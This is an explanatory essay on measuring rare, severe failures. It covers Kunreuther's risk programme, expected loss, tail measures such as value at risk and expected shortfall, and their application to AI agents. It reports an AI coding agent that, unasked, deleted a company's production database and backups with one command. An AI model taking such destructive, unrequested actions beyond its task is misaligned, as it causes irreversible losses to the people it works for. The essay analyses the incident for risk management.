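# Measuring and Managing Rare, Severe Failures: Kunreuther's Work on High-Consequence Risk and AI Incident Metrics

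## What is a low-probability, high-consequence event?

A low-probability, high-consequence event is unlikely in any one period or use but causes very large or irreversible harm when it happens. Researchers in insurance, disaster policy and industrial safety use the term for severe floods, earthquakes, reactor accidents, chemical releases and terrorist attacks. The people who must prepare for such an event have usually never lived through one, so they have little experience for judging how much preparation is enough.

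A flooded house is an ordinary example of a low-probability, high-consequence event. In *High Stakes Decision Making*, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002) imagine a homeowner on the banks of the "Brown River", which is not particularly known for flooding. A severe flood could still wreck the house, and the owner must decide whether to insure against it.

Industrial accidents are at the other end of the scale. In 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The leak killed more than 3,000 people and injured thousands more in the surrounding villages, according to Wharton Magazine. Two years later, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded and suffered a core melt, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and melts.

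In a much smaller case, an AI coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write code and run commands on its own, deleted the live database of PocketOS in April 2026. PocketOS supplies software to car rental businesses. Jacobs (2026) identifies the agent as the Cursor editor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It sent a single command to the company's cloud provider, Railway, that deleted the data within nine seconds. The command also deleted the backups, which were on the same storage volume, and the newest remaining copy was three months old. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes hours of disruption for the rental firms and bookings that staff had to reconstruct by hand.

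Most of what the press reported about PocketOS comes from its founder, Jer Crane. The accounts agree about the loss but differ on how the agent came to cause it. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) mentions a misread instruction to clean up unused resources, while Jacobs and Techzine describe only an attempt to fix a credential problem in a way nobody had asked for.

Losing three months of customer records, as happened at PocketOS, is a disaster for a small company. But nobody died, and a chemical-safety regulator would ignore it. Whether an event is "high consequence" therefore depends on whose loss it is, and anyone counting such events has to say beforehand how large a loss must be to qualify.

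### A probability needs a unit

A chance of "1 in 100" means nothing without a unit, such as per year, per car trip, per task or per plant. The event also needs clear boundaries. In *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Strategies in an Uncertain World*, Kunreuther and Lerner-Lam (2002) ask how likely New York City is to have an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or greater next year, and what it would cost. Before answering, an expert has to know what area counts as New York City, whether "next year" starts today or on 1 January, and what counts as an indirect loss. Two experts who define these terms differently will give different numbers even if they agree about the geology.

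Changing the unit can turn a number that sounds negligible into one that sounds alarming. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues give the case of a firm with a plant that will stand for 25 years. The chance of an earthquake is 1 in 100 in any one year and about 1 in 5 over the life of the plant. The two figures describe the same danger, and a short formula connects them:

P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

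Here p is the chance per unit and n is the number of units. The formula assumes that the chance stays the same and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of a year without an earthquake is 0.99, the chance of 25 such years in a row is 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78, and that leaves 22% for at least one earthquake. (Simply multiplying 1 in 100 by 25 gives 25%, which is slightly too high because it counts some plant lifetimes twice, namely those with more than one earthquake.)

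Their second example is driving. If the chance of a serious accident is 0.00001 on each trip, the chance of at least one over 50 years of driving is one third. By the same formula, this implies roughly 40,500 trips, or a little over two a day.

The probability also depends on how many plants or tasks are counted. Suppose, for illustration, that one reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a core melt each year. A country with 100 such reactors then has about a 1 in 100 chance of at least one core melt each year. The operator of a single plant and the national regulator could correctly quote probabilities that differ by a factor of about 100. Or suppose that a coding agent destroys important data once in 100,000 tasks on average. A service that runs 2,000 tasks a day would complete 100,000 tasks in 50 days, with about a 63% chance of at least one such loss in that time.

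### The basic terms

In a hypothetical example, a company lets an agent carry out 10,000 tasks in a month. The *exposure* is the number of occasions on which a failure could have occurred, here 10,000. The agent fails at 100 tasks, so its *average error rate* is 1%. This rate is the number of failures of every kind divided by the number of tasks, with each failure counting the same.

Ninety-nine of the failures cost $50 each to fix. The other wiped a database and cost $200,000. These amounts measure *severity*, the harm a failure does. If the company had announced in advance that any loss above $100,000 counts as a *severe failure*, it had one that month, a rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks.

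Severity can be measured in money, deaths, the number of people affected, or a set of grades, and the choice affects which events count as more severe. Kunreuther and Lerner-Lam point out that a measure based on lost life expectancy gives more weight to a young person's death than to an old person's, whereas a count of deaths treats the two alike.

*Expected loss* is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For one task in the example it is:

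(99/10,000 × $50) + (1/10,000 × $200,000) ≈ $20.50

The expected loss of $20.50 is the average the company pays per task, though each individual task costs nothing, $50, or $200,000. If all 10,000 tasks are ordered from least to most expensive, the *tail* is the far end, where the rare and very large losses are. In this example, the tail contains only the $200,000 task.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose the agent had tried to delete a database three other times that month, and a confirmation prompt had stopped it each time. Those would be three near misses, and they would not appear in the company's loss figures because they cost nothing. PocketOS had no such prompt. In the post that Business Today reproduced, Crane complained that Railway's system carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation.

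Kunreuther and Lerner-Lam list four common meanings of "risk." It can mean a probability, as in the risk of catching AIDS from an infected needle, or a consequence, as when the risk of letting a parking meter expire is a ticket. It can also mean a general threat, as in "How great is the risk of riding a motorcycle?" In some technical uses, it means any departure from what people expected, including a welcome one. People can therefore disagree about whether a risk is "small" because one means the probability and another means the harm.

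### High-stakes decisions

Someone usually has a decision to make before the event. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues call a decision high-stakes when it could lead to large financial or emotional losses, or both, and is expensive to reverse later. The homeowner on the Brown River who goes without insurance can change her mind before a flood, but not once the water is in her house.

Under this definition, a decision can be high-stakes whether a loss is likely or unlikely. Choosing a treatment for a serious illness, for example, is a high-stakes decision even if a bad outcome is quite likely. The paper concentrates on the harder case in which the loss would be large but its probability is low and uncertain.

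The second property, how hard the failure is to reverse, often depends on arrangements made long before anything goes wrong. The deletion at PocketOS did so much damage because the backups shared a volume with the live data. If a recent copy had been stored elsewhere, the same command would have caused only an afternoon's disruption. Jacobs reports that Crane emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. For people managing such risks, it is often simpler to make a mistake easy to undo than to make it less likely.

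The paper, by eleven researchers, grew out of a four-day workshop and reviews about forty years of research on how people make these decisions. Its central finding is that the prospect of catastrophe does little to stop people from relying on simple rules of thumb, and it lists the biases that result. The evidence is mostly about individuals. The researchers believe most of the lessons also apply to firms and governments, which is reasonable but not a finding of the paper, and they list group and organisational decisions as a subject for further research.

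### Howard Kunreuther and his programme

Howard Kunreuther (1938–2023), the first author of that paper, was an American economist who spent most of his career studying events of this kind. According to Penn Almanac, his interest began in the years after the 1964 Alaska earthquake, when he joined the Institute for Defense Analysis and began to study how society could make better decisions about such disasters. He moved to the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School of business in 1972. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who met him that year, described the main theme of his career as how people respond to improbable events with large consequences, both before and after they happen, in *The First Modern Behavioral Economist* (The Regulatory Review, 2024).

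Economists had tended to assume that people and firms weighed the long-term chance of a disaster rationally and invested accordingly. Kunreuther, who called himself an "irrational economist", was one of the first to stress that they often do not, according to The Wharton School's obituary, *Howard C. Kunreuther*.

The Bhopal accident prompted Kunreuther and his colleague Paul Kleindorfer to found the Wharton Risk Management and Decision Processes Center in 1985. Kunreuther told Knowledge at Wharton that he learned of the accident while visiting the chief executive of Rohm and Haas, a chemical company, to discuss environmental risks, and that the company was very concerned about it. The centre's early projects covered chemical accidents, why people fail to insure against natural hazards, and the search for a place to store high-level radioactive waste. *Commemorating Howard Kunreuther* (The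 Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that the centre also brought researchers and outside organisations together to work on industrial accidents, terrorism and climate change.

*Risk Analysis and Risk Management in an Uncertain World* (Kunreuther, 2002) sets out the programme that connects this work. The programme uses risk assessment and risk perception to develop options for risk management. In a summary written the same year, Kunreuther and Lerner-Lam define each of these three parts and say who does it.

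Risk assessment organises scientific knowledge about a hazard. For the Brown River, engineers and physical scientists would estimate how often the river floods and how much damage a flood would do, and state how uncertain those estimates are. Risk perception covers how people judge a danger and what they do about it. Social scientists would find out whether homeowners treat a 1 in 100 chance of a flood each year as a reason to act or as something that will never happen. Risk management is the choice of policy tools, such as insurance, subsidies, fines, regulations and building standards, often in partnerships between government and private firms.

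The three parts depend on one another. An insurer can calculate a fair premium from engineers' estimates and still sell almost no policies because homeowners think their own risk is close to zero. Kunreuther and Lerner-Lam say that even the first part, risk assessment, involves subjective judgement at every stage, starting with how the analyst frames the problem and which consequences the analyst includes.

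### Why 11 September 2001 sharpened the programme

In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Insuring Against Terror*, Kunreuther, who was on sabbatical in New York at the time, calls the terrorist attack on the World Trade Center "the ultimate low-probability event". The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed some 3,000 people, and he and his colleagues wrote soon afterwards that the damage and lost business could reach $40 billion.

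The attacks strained all three parts of the programme, starting with assessment. Kunreuther and Lerner-Lam note that analysts have well-developed, though still uncertain, models of the probabilities and consequences of natural disasters. They consider terrorism risks much harder to estimate, perhaps impossible, and ask whether some extreme risks are beyond what science can deal with. One reason is that a terrorist, unlike a river, responds to defences by looking for another way in. The psychologist Paul Slovic called terrorism "a new species of trouble" because the analyst faces an intelligent and motivated opponent and needs game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, as well as statistics.

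Better estimates would not have been enough. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues point out that terrorists had already attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 and had since destroyed two American embassies in Africa, and that there was ample information that known terrorists were training as pilots. They attribute much of the failure to people's difficulty in contemplating such a threat and acting on it. Managing the risk was also difficult because insurers raised their premiums for terrorism cover or stopped offering it.

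Other risk analysts changed their priorities at the same time. The Society for Risk Analysis' *RISK newsletter* (2002) reports that the society's annual meeting in Seattle in December 2001 included special sessions on 11 September and the anthrax letters. It also lists Kunreuther as a winner of the society's Distinguished Achievement Award. His 2002 paper suggests how the society's members could apply their expertise to terrorism.

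### The question for AI systems

AI agents raise a version of the same problem. News accounts of PocketOS describe one large loss but do not report how many tasks agents complete with similar access to live systems. Without that number, nobody can calculate a failure rate or tell from these accounts how improbable the event was. Techzine reports that the tools involved are standard and that vendors market them for professional use, which suggests that the number is large.

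An AI system that is right 99% of the time may still do something irreversible in the remaining 1%. If it performs 1,000 tasks a day, it fails at ten of them. Its accuracy is 99% whether those failures are ten misspelt file names or nine misspelt file names and a deleted database.

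## Why does an average error rate hide severe failures?

An average error rate ignores how severe each failure is. Calculating an expected loss, which weights failures by severity, helps a good deal, but two systems with the same expected loss can still be dangerous in very different ways. The two measures have different faults, and a 1981 definition of risk shows where each comes from.

### Risk as a list

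Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a risk analysis as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible event gets one line with three entries, a "triplet", and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here, s is the scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage it does. The list is short for the company whose agent failed at 100 of 10,000 tasks and wiped a database in one of those failures.

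| What can happen | How likely, per task | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary failure | 99 in 10,000 | $50 to fix |
| A wiped database | 1 in 10,000 | $200,000 lost |

The 1% error rate is the sum of the middle column and leaves out the right-hand column. The expected loss of about $20.50 uses every number in the table, but a reader can't reconstruct the table from that figure alone.

Kaplan and Garrick prefer to describe risk as "probability and consequence" rather than the common "probability times consequence", because multiplying can give a rare disaster the same value as a common nuisance. They write that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk. They would rather draw a curve that shows, for each size of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. They want several such curves, because the analyst is usually unsure of the frequencies and should show how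 unsure.

A list can also leave things out. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government estimate of accident risks at nuclear plants, worried about scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answer that the analyst should add a last row called "other" and estimate its probability from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. This is a sensible way to get a probability, but it's hard to see what consequences to enter in the right-hand column for a disaster nobody has imagined.

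Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply the triplet to AI. They want developers to write out how a hazard leads to harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each scenario. They object that most published estimates measure only a model's capabilities. An analyst would use a capability score as an input when estimating likelihood and severity, but the score measures neither.

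### Same error rate, a hundredfold difference in loss

Suppose two systems each carry out one million tasks and fail at 10,000 of them, so both have an error rate of 1%. Every failure of system X costs $10. System Y has 9,999 failures that cost $10 each and one that costs $10 million.

X: 10,000 × $10 = $100,000

Y: (9,999 × $10) + $10,000,000 = $10,099,990

Y's failures cost about 101 times as much as X's, and no amount of care in measuring the error rate would reveal it.

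The error rate is also a bad guide to what the engineers should fix. If they remove 5,000 of Y's cheap failures, the error rate halves and the company saves $50,000, about 0.5% of its losses. If they prevent the one expensive failure instead, the company saves 99% of its losses, but the error rate only falls from 1% to 0.9999%. A team that earns its bonus by lowering the error rate will work on the cheap failures and might never get to the expensive one.

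Real language models show a milder version of this. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compares models by how quickly their errors thin out as severity rises, with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − bm

N is the number of errors of severity m or more, and a small b means that severe errors are relatively common. Ministral-14B, a language model with an error rate of 0.586, had the same error rate as another model to three decimal places, yet their values of b differed by 0.47. That gap changes the ratio between the two models' error counts by a factor of about three with each step up the severity scale. The scores come from AI judges calibrated on human ratings, so the result depends on how well those judges grade severity. The paper also classes 17 of its 21 distributions as non-exponential, so a single slope only roughly summarizes most of them. Even so, two models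 with practically the same error rate had clearly different mixtures of small and large errors.

### Same expected loss, different odds

Expected loss separates X from Y because X loses 10 cents a task on average and Y loses $10.10. It is much worse at separating the following pair.

System A fails on 1% of tasks, and each failure costs $1,000. System B fails on one task in a million, and each failure costs $10 million.

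A: 1/100 × $1,000 = $10 per task

B: 1/1,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $10 per task

Over a million tasks, the expected loss is $10 million for both. With A, the company should expect 10,000 failures, give or take a couple of hundred, so its loss will almost certainly fall between $9.7 million and $10.3 million.

With B, the bill could hardly be less certain. If B's failures are independent of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare events over many chances. When the average number of events is 1, the probability of exactly k events is e⁻¹/k!, which gives these odds:

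| Failures of B in a million tasks | Total loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 37% |
| One | $10 million | 37% |
| Two | $20 million | 18% |
| Three or more | $30 million or more | 8% |

B has a 37% chance of costing nothing and a 26% chance of costing at least twice the average. B looks 10,000 times better than A by error rate, but the two look the same by expected loss. The error rate is misleading because it leaves out severity. Expected loss includes severity but leaves out the spread of possible losses, which is what the company has to worry about with B.

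### Haimes's criticism of the expected value

Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer at the University of Virginia, argued for years that analysts should stop using the expected value as their only measure of risk. In a 1992 abstract, *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value*, he points out that managers care about the particular case in front of them. The average across similar cases is of little use to someone who will face only one.

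His other complaint is that using the expected value fixes an exchange rate between rare, very damaging events and frequent, minor ones before the decision-maker has seen either. Haimes, Li and colleagues (1996), in *Risk-Based Evaluation of Flood Warning and Preparedness Systems*, write that the expected value "precommensurates" the two. For A and B, the rate is 10,000 losses of $1,000 for one loss of $10 million. A manager might accept that rate, but the calculation applies it without her agreement.

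Haimes's remedy, which he developed with a colleague in 1984, is to divide the possible outcomes into ranges by probability and report the average damage within each range, next to the overall average. In finance, the average within the worst range goes by the name of expected shortfall. Haimes and colleagues tried the method on flood plans for Moorefield, West Virginia:

| Option | Cost per year | Average damage per year | Average damage in the worst 1% of years |
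|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $377,000 | $6.66 million |
| Flood warnings | $50,000 | $159,000 | $4.09 million |
| Flood protection works | $865,000 | $204,000 | $5.71 million |
| Both | $915,000 | $84,000 | $3.35 million |

The protection works cut the average damage by 46%, which sounds as if they remove nearly half the danger. But they cut the damage in the worst 1% of years by only 14%. This makes sense, because the plan protects the town only up to the kind of flood that comes once in 50 years, and the worst 1% of years bring bigger floods than that. A town council that saw only the average would badly overestimate its safety in a really bad year. (The warning system does better on both measures and costs far less, though the $50,000 is an assumed figure.)

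Stedinger, Heath and Thompson (1996), in *Risk Analysis for Dam Safety Evaluation*, agree that averages play down catastrophes. In their example, a hypothetical dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, and failure would cause $70 million of damage. Raising the dam and widening the spillway would cut the chance of failure to 1 in 100,000, but a failure of the higher dam would cause $100 million of damage, and the wider spillway would make some moderate floods slightly worse. The expected damage is $480,800 a year for the existing dam and $484,100 for the modified one. By this measure, the existing dam is better by less than 1%, even though it is ten times as likely to fail.

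Dam failure accounts for only about $7,000 of the old dam's $480,800 expected loss. Frequent, smaller floods account for nearly all the rest. The rare event made up most of system Y's expected loss but contributes little here, so one can't assume that a large catastrophe will noticeably raise the average.

Stedinger and colleagues, however, reject Haimes's remedy because its results depend on the cutoff the analyst chooses for the worst years. In the worst 1 in 10,000 years, the old dam averages $70 million of damage and the new one $23 million, because the new one usually survives. In the worst 1 in 100,000 years, both dams fail, and the old one averages $70 million and the new one $100 million. An analyst can therefore make either dam look better by moving the cutoff. Stedinger and colleagues would instead choose levels of damage that matter to the people involved and report how likely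 each design is to exceed them. This seems right, and it doesn't refute Haimes's objection to relying on a single average.

In *Beyond Expected Value*, Males (2002) later gave similar advice to the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had commissioned both of these studies. He wanted decision-makers to see other measures alongside the expected value, so that they could choose a plan with smaller but more certain benefits.

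### What makes system B different

Suppose the company has $15 million to pay for failures. This is plenty with A. With B, one failure leaves the company with $5 million and two bankrupt it, and the chance of two or more is 26%. The expected loss of $10 million is an average over good and bad possible futures, but a bankrupt company has stopped trading and can't benefit from the good ones.

Insurance can solve this problem if enough companies share the loss, because sharing makes B's cost to each company almost as predictable as A's. If 1,000 companies each run B for a million tasks and split the bill, they should expect about 1,000 failures in total, and each company's share will probably be between $9.4 million and $10.6 million.

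But the pool works only if the failures are independent. If all 1,000 companies run the same model and one faulty update triggers the failure everywhere, the claims arrive together. In the extreme case, where the companies always fail at the same moments, the pool has a 37% chance of paying nothing and a 26% chance of owing at least $20 billion. Pooling then doesn't make losses any more predictable. The same is true for an insurer whose customers all live beside one river.

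Money can't repair some failures, such as a death or the loss of customer records that exist nowhere else, although the examples so far have given every failure a dollar cost. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that irreversible harm shifts the burden of proof onto whoever claims that a system is safe, partly because researchers can't ethically run such a system until it fails. Irreversibility also takes away the chance to learn from inexpensive failures. After 10,000 tasks with A, the company has lost about $100,000 over about 100 failures and can start fixing the cause, but it can't learn from a failure of B until it has lost $10 million.

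Until then, B's record looks perfect. In a trial of 10,000 tasks, B has a 99% chance of not failing once. The company would then estimate its expected loss at $0 per task, when the true figure is $10. In the other 1% of trials, B usually fails once, and the estimate is $1,000 per task, a hundred times too high. No trial of this length can produce an estimate close to $10. Even a trial of a million tasks has a 37% chance of recording no failures.

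Researchers who study language models face the same problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies behaviours that are too rare to appear in average-case evaluation but disproportionately harmful when they occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that even if a "safe" model rarely produces harmful outputs, they would still occur at the scale of real deployment.

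Kaplan and Garrick tell the story of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. If asked beforehand whether reaching inside was risky, he would have said of course not. However many times he had collected his mail without trouble, that record would not have made it any safer to reach in with the snake there.

### The expected-utility objection

An economist could accept all these examples and still defend a single number by arguing that the analyst averaged the wrong quantity. A $10 million loss doesn't have to count as exactly 10,000 times as bad as a $1,000 loss. The company can give each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good or bad it would be, and average the utilities instead of the dollars. If two failures would bankrupt the company, that outcome gets a very low utility, as does anything irreversible.

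This is hard to fault as a theory of how to choose, and it does distinguish A from B. Suppose the company squares its total loss over the million tasks, so that losing $20 million is four times as bad as losing $10 million. B is then twice as bad as A. If the company cubes the loss instead, B is five times as bad.

The failure data can't determine which weights are right. The result also depends on what the company applies the weights to. Decision theorists would weight the total loss, but a severity scale for individual incidents scores each failure separately, and squaring each failure separately makes B 10,000 times as bad as A. The people affected may also want different weights. A company with $15 million would be bankrupted by either a $20 million accident or a $100 million one, so it has little reason of its own to care about the difference, though its customers and neighbours have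 plenty of reason to care.

Weighting also doesn't improve a poor estimate of the probability. Suppose B really fails once in 100,000 tasks instead of once in a million. Its expected loss is then $100 per task, but it still has a 90% chance of completing a 10,000-task trial without a failure, so the trial would barely help the company tell the two rates apart. The more weight the company gives to very large losses, the more its final answer depends on the probabilities of those losses, which it knows least about.

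A simpler reply, and I think the decisive one, is that an analyst can't calculate expected utility from an error rate or an expected loss in dollars. The calculation requires the list of outcomes and their probabilities. An economist who wants the company to maximise expected utility should therefore want it to record severe failures separately. Kaplan and Garrick allow that a utility function can turn a risk curve into one number, but only with "a great loss of information". They suggest comparing the curves for two designs and asking whether the safer one is worth the extra money.

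Some theorists go further and abandon expected utility for such cases. Geiger (2024), in *Catastrophic risk*, bases a method for assessing rare extreme events on a non-expected-utility framework. The case for reporting severe failures separately doesn't require rejecting expected utility.

The economist is still right that somebody has to weigh the catastrophe against other things, because looking only at the worst case could justify spending any sum to prevent it. A company can't work out from a table of severe failures how much to spend on preventing them. If $2 a task would eliminate B's failures, the company should pay it. If it would take $1,000 a task, the company would do better to look for another safeguard or not run B at all. Kaplan and Garrick similarly hold that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that a large one may be acceptable if enough benefit comes with it.

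### When one average is enough

For many systems, such as System A, a single average is enough. System A's failures are small, so no single one threatens the company, and frequent enough for a short trial to measure their rate. They are independent, so their total is predictable, and reversible, so the company has time to notice and correct a problem. With failures like these, the company needs to know little more than the expected loss. If they all cost about the same, even the error rate is enough.

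Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, says that machine learning has generally focused on average-case accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems worry about the worst case, as Frueh (2025) reports in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania says that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, whereas safety-critical systems require an error rate of about one in a billion. A system that is 97 percent accurate makes 30,000 errors in a million tasks, which might be fine for sorting holiday photographs but would be intolerable for detecting pedestrians. Navaie cautions that the one-in-a-billion figure comes from aviation, and that research on AI alignment lacks the long accident records and well-defined failure modes that make such a target meaningful.

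An average error rate can hide a severe failure even when each error is small, if the errors share a cause. Suppose an AI system prepares tax returns and makes a $50 mistake in 1% of them. If the mistakes are unrelated, the firm corrects each one as it turns up, and the average describes the problem well. If they all come from one misread rule, the error rate is still 1%, but 10,000 customers may receive penalty notices in the same week.

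## Which measures describe the worst losses?

A company that has decided to report its severe losses separately still has to choose how to describe them. The usual choices are the exceedance probability, value at risk and expected shortfall, which can give very different numbers for the same danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a company owns a chemical plant with these possible losses from accidents in any one year:

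| What happens | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No accident | $0 | 0.90 |
| A small fire | $1 million | 0.09 |
| A fire that destroys a warehouse | $10 million | 0.009 |
| An explosion that wrecks the neighbourhood | $1 billion | 0.001 |

The expected loss is:

(0.09 × $1 million) + (0.009 × $10 million) + (0.001 × $1 billion) = $1.18 million

In 90% of years the company loses nothing, and 85% of the expected loss comes from an explosion that should happen about once in 1,000 years.

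### Exceedance probability

The *exceedance probability* is the chance that the loss in a stated period reaches or passes a given size:

EP(x) = P(L ≥ x)

L is the loss for the year, and x is the size in question. The probability that the plant's L is at least x is the sum of the probabilities of every loss of size x or larger.

| Size of loss | Exceedance probability | Return period |
|---|---|---|
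| $1 million or more | 0.09 + 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.10 | 10 years |
| $10 million or more | 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01 | 100 years |
| $1 billion | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

The *return period* of a loss is 1 divided by its exceedance probability. If a loss has a return period of 100 years, there is a 1% chance of a loss at least that large every year, including the year after one occurs.

Plotting these probabilities against the size of the loss gives an exceedance probability curve. Kaplan and Garrick preferred this kind of curve to a single number. The plant's curve has three steps because only three losses are possible. A hurricane can cause a loss of almost any size, so insurers need a smoother curve, which they have to draw without thousands of years of records.

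### How insurers build the curve

In the 1800s, insurers kept track of the buildings they covered by sticking tacks in a wall map, according to the Wharton Risk Center's *Managing Large-Scale Risks in a New Era of Catastrophes* (2008), which Kunreuther wrote with five other lead authors. Most insurers had given up the maps by the 1960s because they took too much work. Computer models of catastrophes appeared in the late 1980s, and they have four parts:

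- *Hazard*: the paths and wind speeds of possible hurricanes.
- *Inventory*: the buildings at risk, with their location, construction, height and age.
- *Vulnerability*: how much damage a given wind would do to each building.
- *Loss*: what the damage would cost, including indirect costs such as lost business and moving people out of their homes.

Latchman explains in *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes* how modellers get from these parts to a curve. He worked for AIR Worldwide, one of the firms that sell such models. The modellers simulate perhaps 10,000 versions of the same year. Some have no hurricanes and others have several, for a total of maybe 30,000 storms. For each storm, the model estimates the cost of repairing each building as a share of its value. The modellers add up the insurer's losses for each simulated year and sort the years from largest loss to smallest. The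 worst year's loss has an exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000. The 40th worst has an exceedance probability of 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%, which is a return period of 250 years.

Risk Management Solutions, another modelling firm, estimated a curve for the Wharton Risk Center from the home insurance policies in force in Florida in 2005. Some points on it are:

| Insured hurricane losses in one year | Probability |
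|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | 42.5% |
| $10 billion or more | 15.0% |
| $25 billion or more | 5.0% |
| $60 billion or more | 1.3% |
| $75 billion or more | 0.81% |
| $100 billion or more | 0.41% |
| $350 billion or more | 0.00012% |

The expected loss was $5.4 billion a year, and there was about a 1 in 20 chance that a year's losses would be more than four times that amount.

The last row should be read with caution because it implies a return period of more than 800,000 years, and no hurricane record is long enough to check that. Models can also be wrong about much more ordinary disasters. Kunreuther (1998) points out in *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage* that losses from the medium-intensity Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles were considerably higher than predicted.

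### Deciding how much an insurer can cover

An insurer can use the curve to decide how many houses to cover. The Wharton Risk Center describes a rule from a 1973 model by Stone, in which the insurer limits its chance of a ruinous year:

P(total claims > nP + S) < p₁

Here n is the number of policies, P is the premium for each, S is the money the insurer already holds, and p₁ is the largest chance of ruin it will accept. Suppose each policy costs $2,000 a year, the insurer holds $50 million, and it will accept only a 1 in 200 chance of ruin. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance of a hurricane that does $100,000 of damage to every house. Because that chance is higher than the insurer will accept, it must be able to pay for the hurricane. Each extra policy adds $100,000 to the possible claims and only $2,000 to the money available, so the insurer can cover at most 510 houses ($50 million ÷ $98,000).

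Insurers often work with one point on the curve. Kunreuther explains that they estimate a *probable maximum loss* for each region and limit it, for example to $250 million for one earthquake zone. A.M. Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, asks them for their projected losses from a 100-year hurricane or a 250-year earthquake.

The Wharton Risk Center also used the Florida data to compare Miami-Dade County with a group of 46 northern counties. Each area had an expected loss of about $900 million a year, but the standard deviation, which measures how far losses typically fall from the average, was $4.2 billion for Miami-Dade and $2.8 billion for the northern counties. Miami-Dade was much more likely to have a catastrophic year, so an insurer would need to hold more money to cover losses there.

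The curve is an estimate, and analysts can draw bands around it to show its uncertainty. In Latchman's example, an insurer's 250-year loss averages $10 million, with a 90% range from $7 million to $19 million. That range reflects only how much damage varies among similar buildings in the same wind. The full uncertainty is larger because the modellers may also have misjudged how often hurricanes strike. As an insurer covers more buildings, the differences between them average out and the band narrows relative to the loss. A mistake about hurricane frequency affects every building, so covering more of them doesn't reduce it.

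### Value at risk

Banks call a point on this curve *value at risk*. It is the loss that a company will not pass with a stated probability α, such as 99%. More exactly, it is the smallest amount x for which the chance of losing x or less is at least α:

VaR_α = min {x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α}

At the chemical plant, the chance of losing nothing is 90%, and the chance of losing $1 million or less is 99%. The 99% value at risk is therefore $1 million.

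This is true of the plant, but it describes the danger poorly. The calculation uses only the fact that losses exceed $1 million in 1% of years, so the size of those losses doesn't affect the result. If the explosion cost $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the expected loss would rise from $1.18 million to about $100 million, but the value at risk would still be $1 million.

Value at risk also depends heavily on the percentage chosen. The plant's value at risk is $10 million at 99.9% and $1 billion at 99.95%. A manager who wanted the plant to look safe would have good reason to report the figure at 99% instead.

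Value at risk has another, less obvious fault. A company could own the whole plant, or it could own half of it and half of an identical plant far away, where accidents happen independently. Its expected loss would be the same either way, but owning two half-shares would spread the risk and make the full $1 billion loss less likely in any one year. Most people would call the second arrangement safer.

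The company's value at risk is five times as high. The chance that at least one of the two plants has a loss of $10 million or more is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. That is above 1%, so the cut-off no longer excludes a warehouse fire. The company pays half of the $10 million, so its value at risk is $5 million. A bank that limited its managers' value at risk would encourage them to put everything in one plant.

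Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and called a measure *coherent* if it had all of them. In terms of losses, they are:

- The risk of two plants together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.
- If every loss doubles, the measured risk doubles.
- If one plant loses at least as much as another whatever happens, its measured risk is at least as high.
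- A certain extra loss of $1 million adds $1 million to the measured risk.

Value at risk always has the last three properties but can lack the first, which mathematicians call *subadditivity*. Each of the two plants has a value at risk of $1 million, but the pair has a value at risk of $10 million.

### Expected shortfall

*Expected shortfall* is the average loss within the worst stated share of cases. For the worst 1% of years at the plant, it is:

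((0.009 × $10 million) + (0.001 × $1 billion)) / 0.01 = $109 million

So at the 99% level, the same plant has a value at risk of $1 million and an expected shortfall of $109 million. Expected shortfall depends on how bad the worst years are, so it would rise to about $10 billion if the explosion cost $100 billion.

Expected shortfall also ranks the two companies sensibly. It is $109 million for the company that owns a whole plant and about $104 million for the company with half-shares in two plants. The improvement is small because an explosion at either plant would still be a disaster.

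Much of the mathematics comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. "Conditional value-at-risk" is another name for expected shortfall, and insurers also call it "tail value at risk". Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way to calculate it without first knowing which years belong to the worst 1%. The tutorial *stochastic risk measures* gives their formula, which looks like this when L is the loss:

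ES_α = min over η of { η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / (1 − α) }

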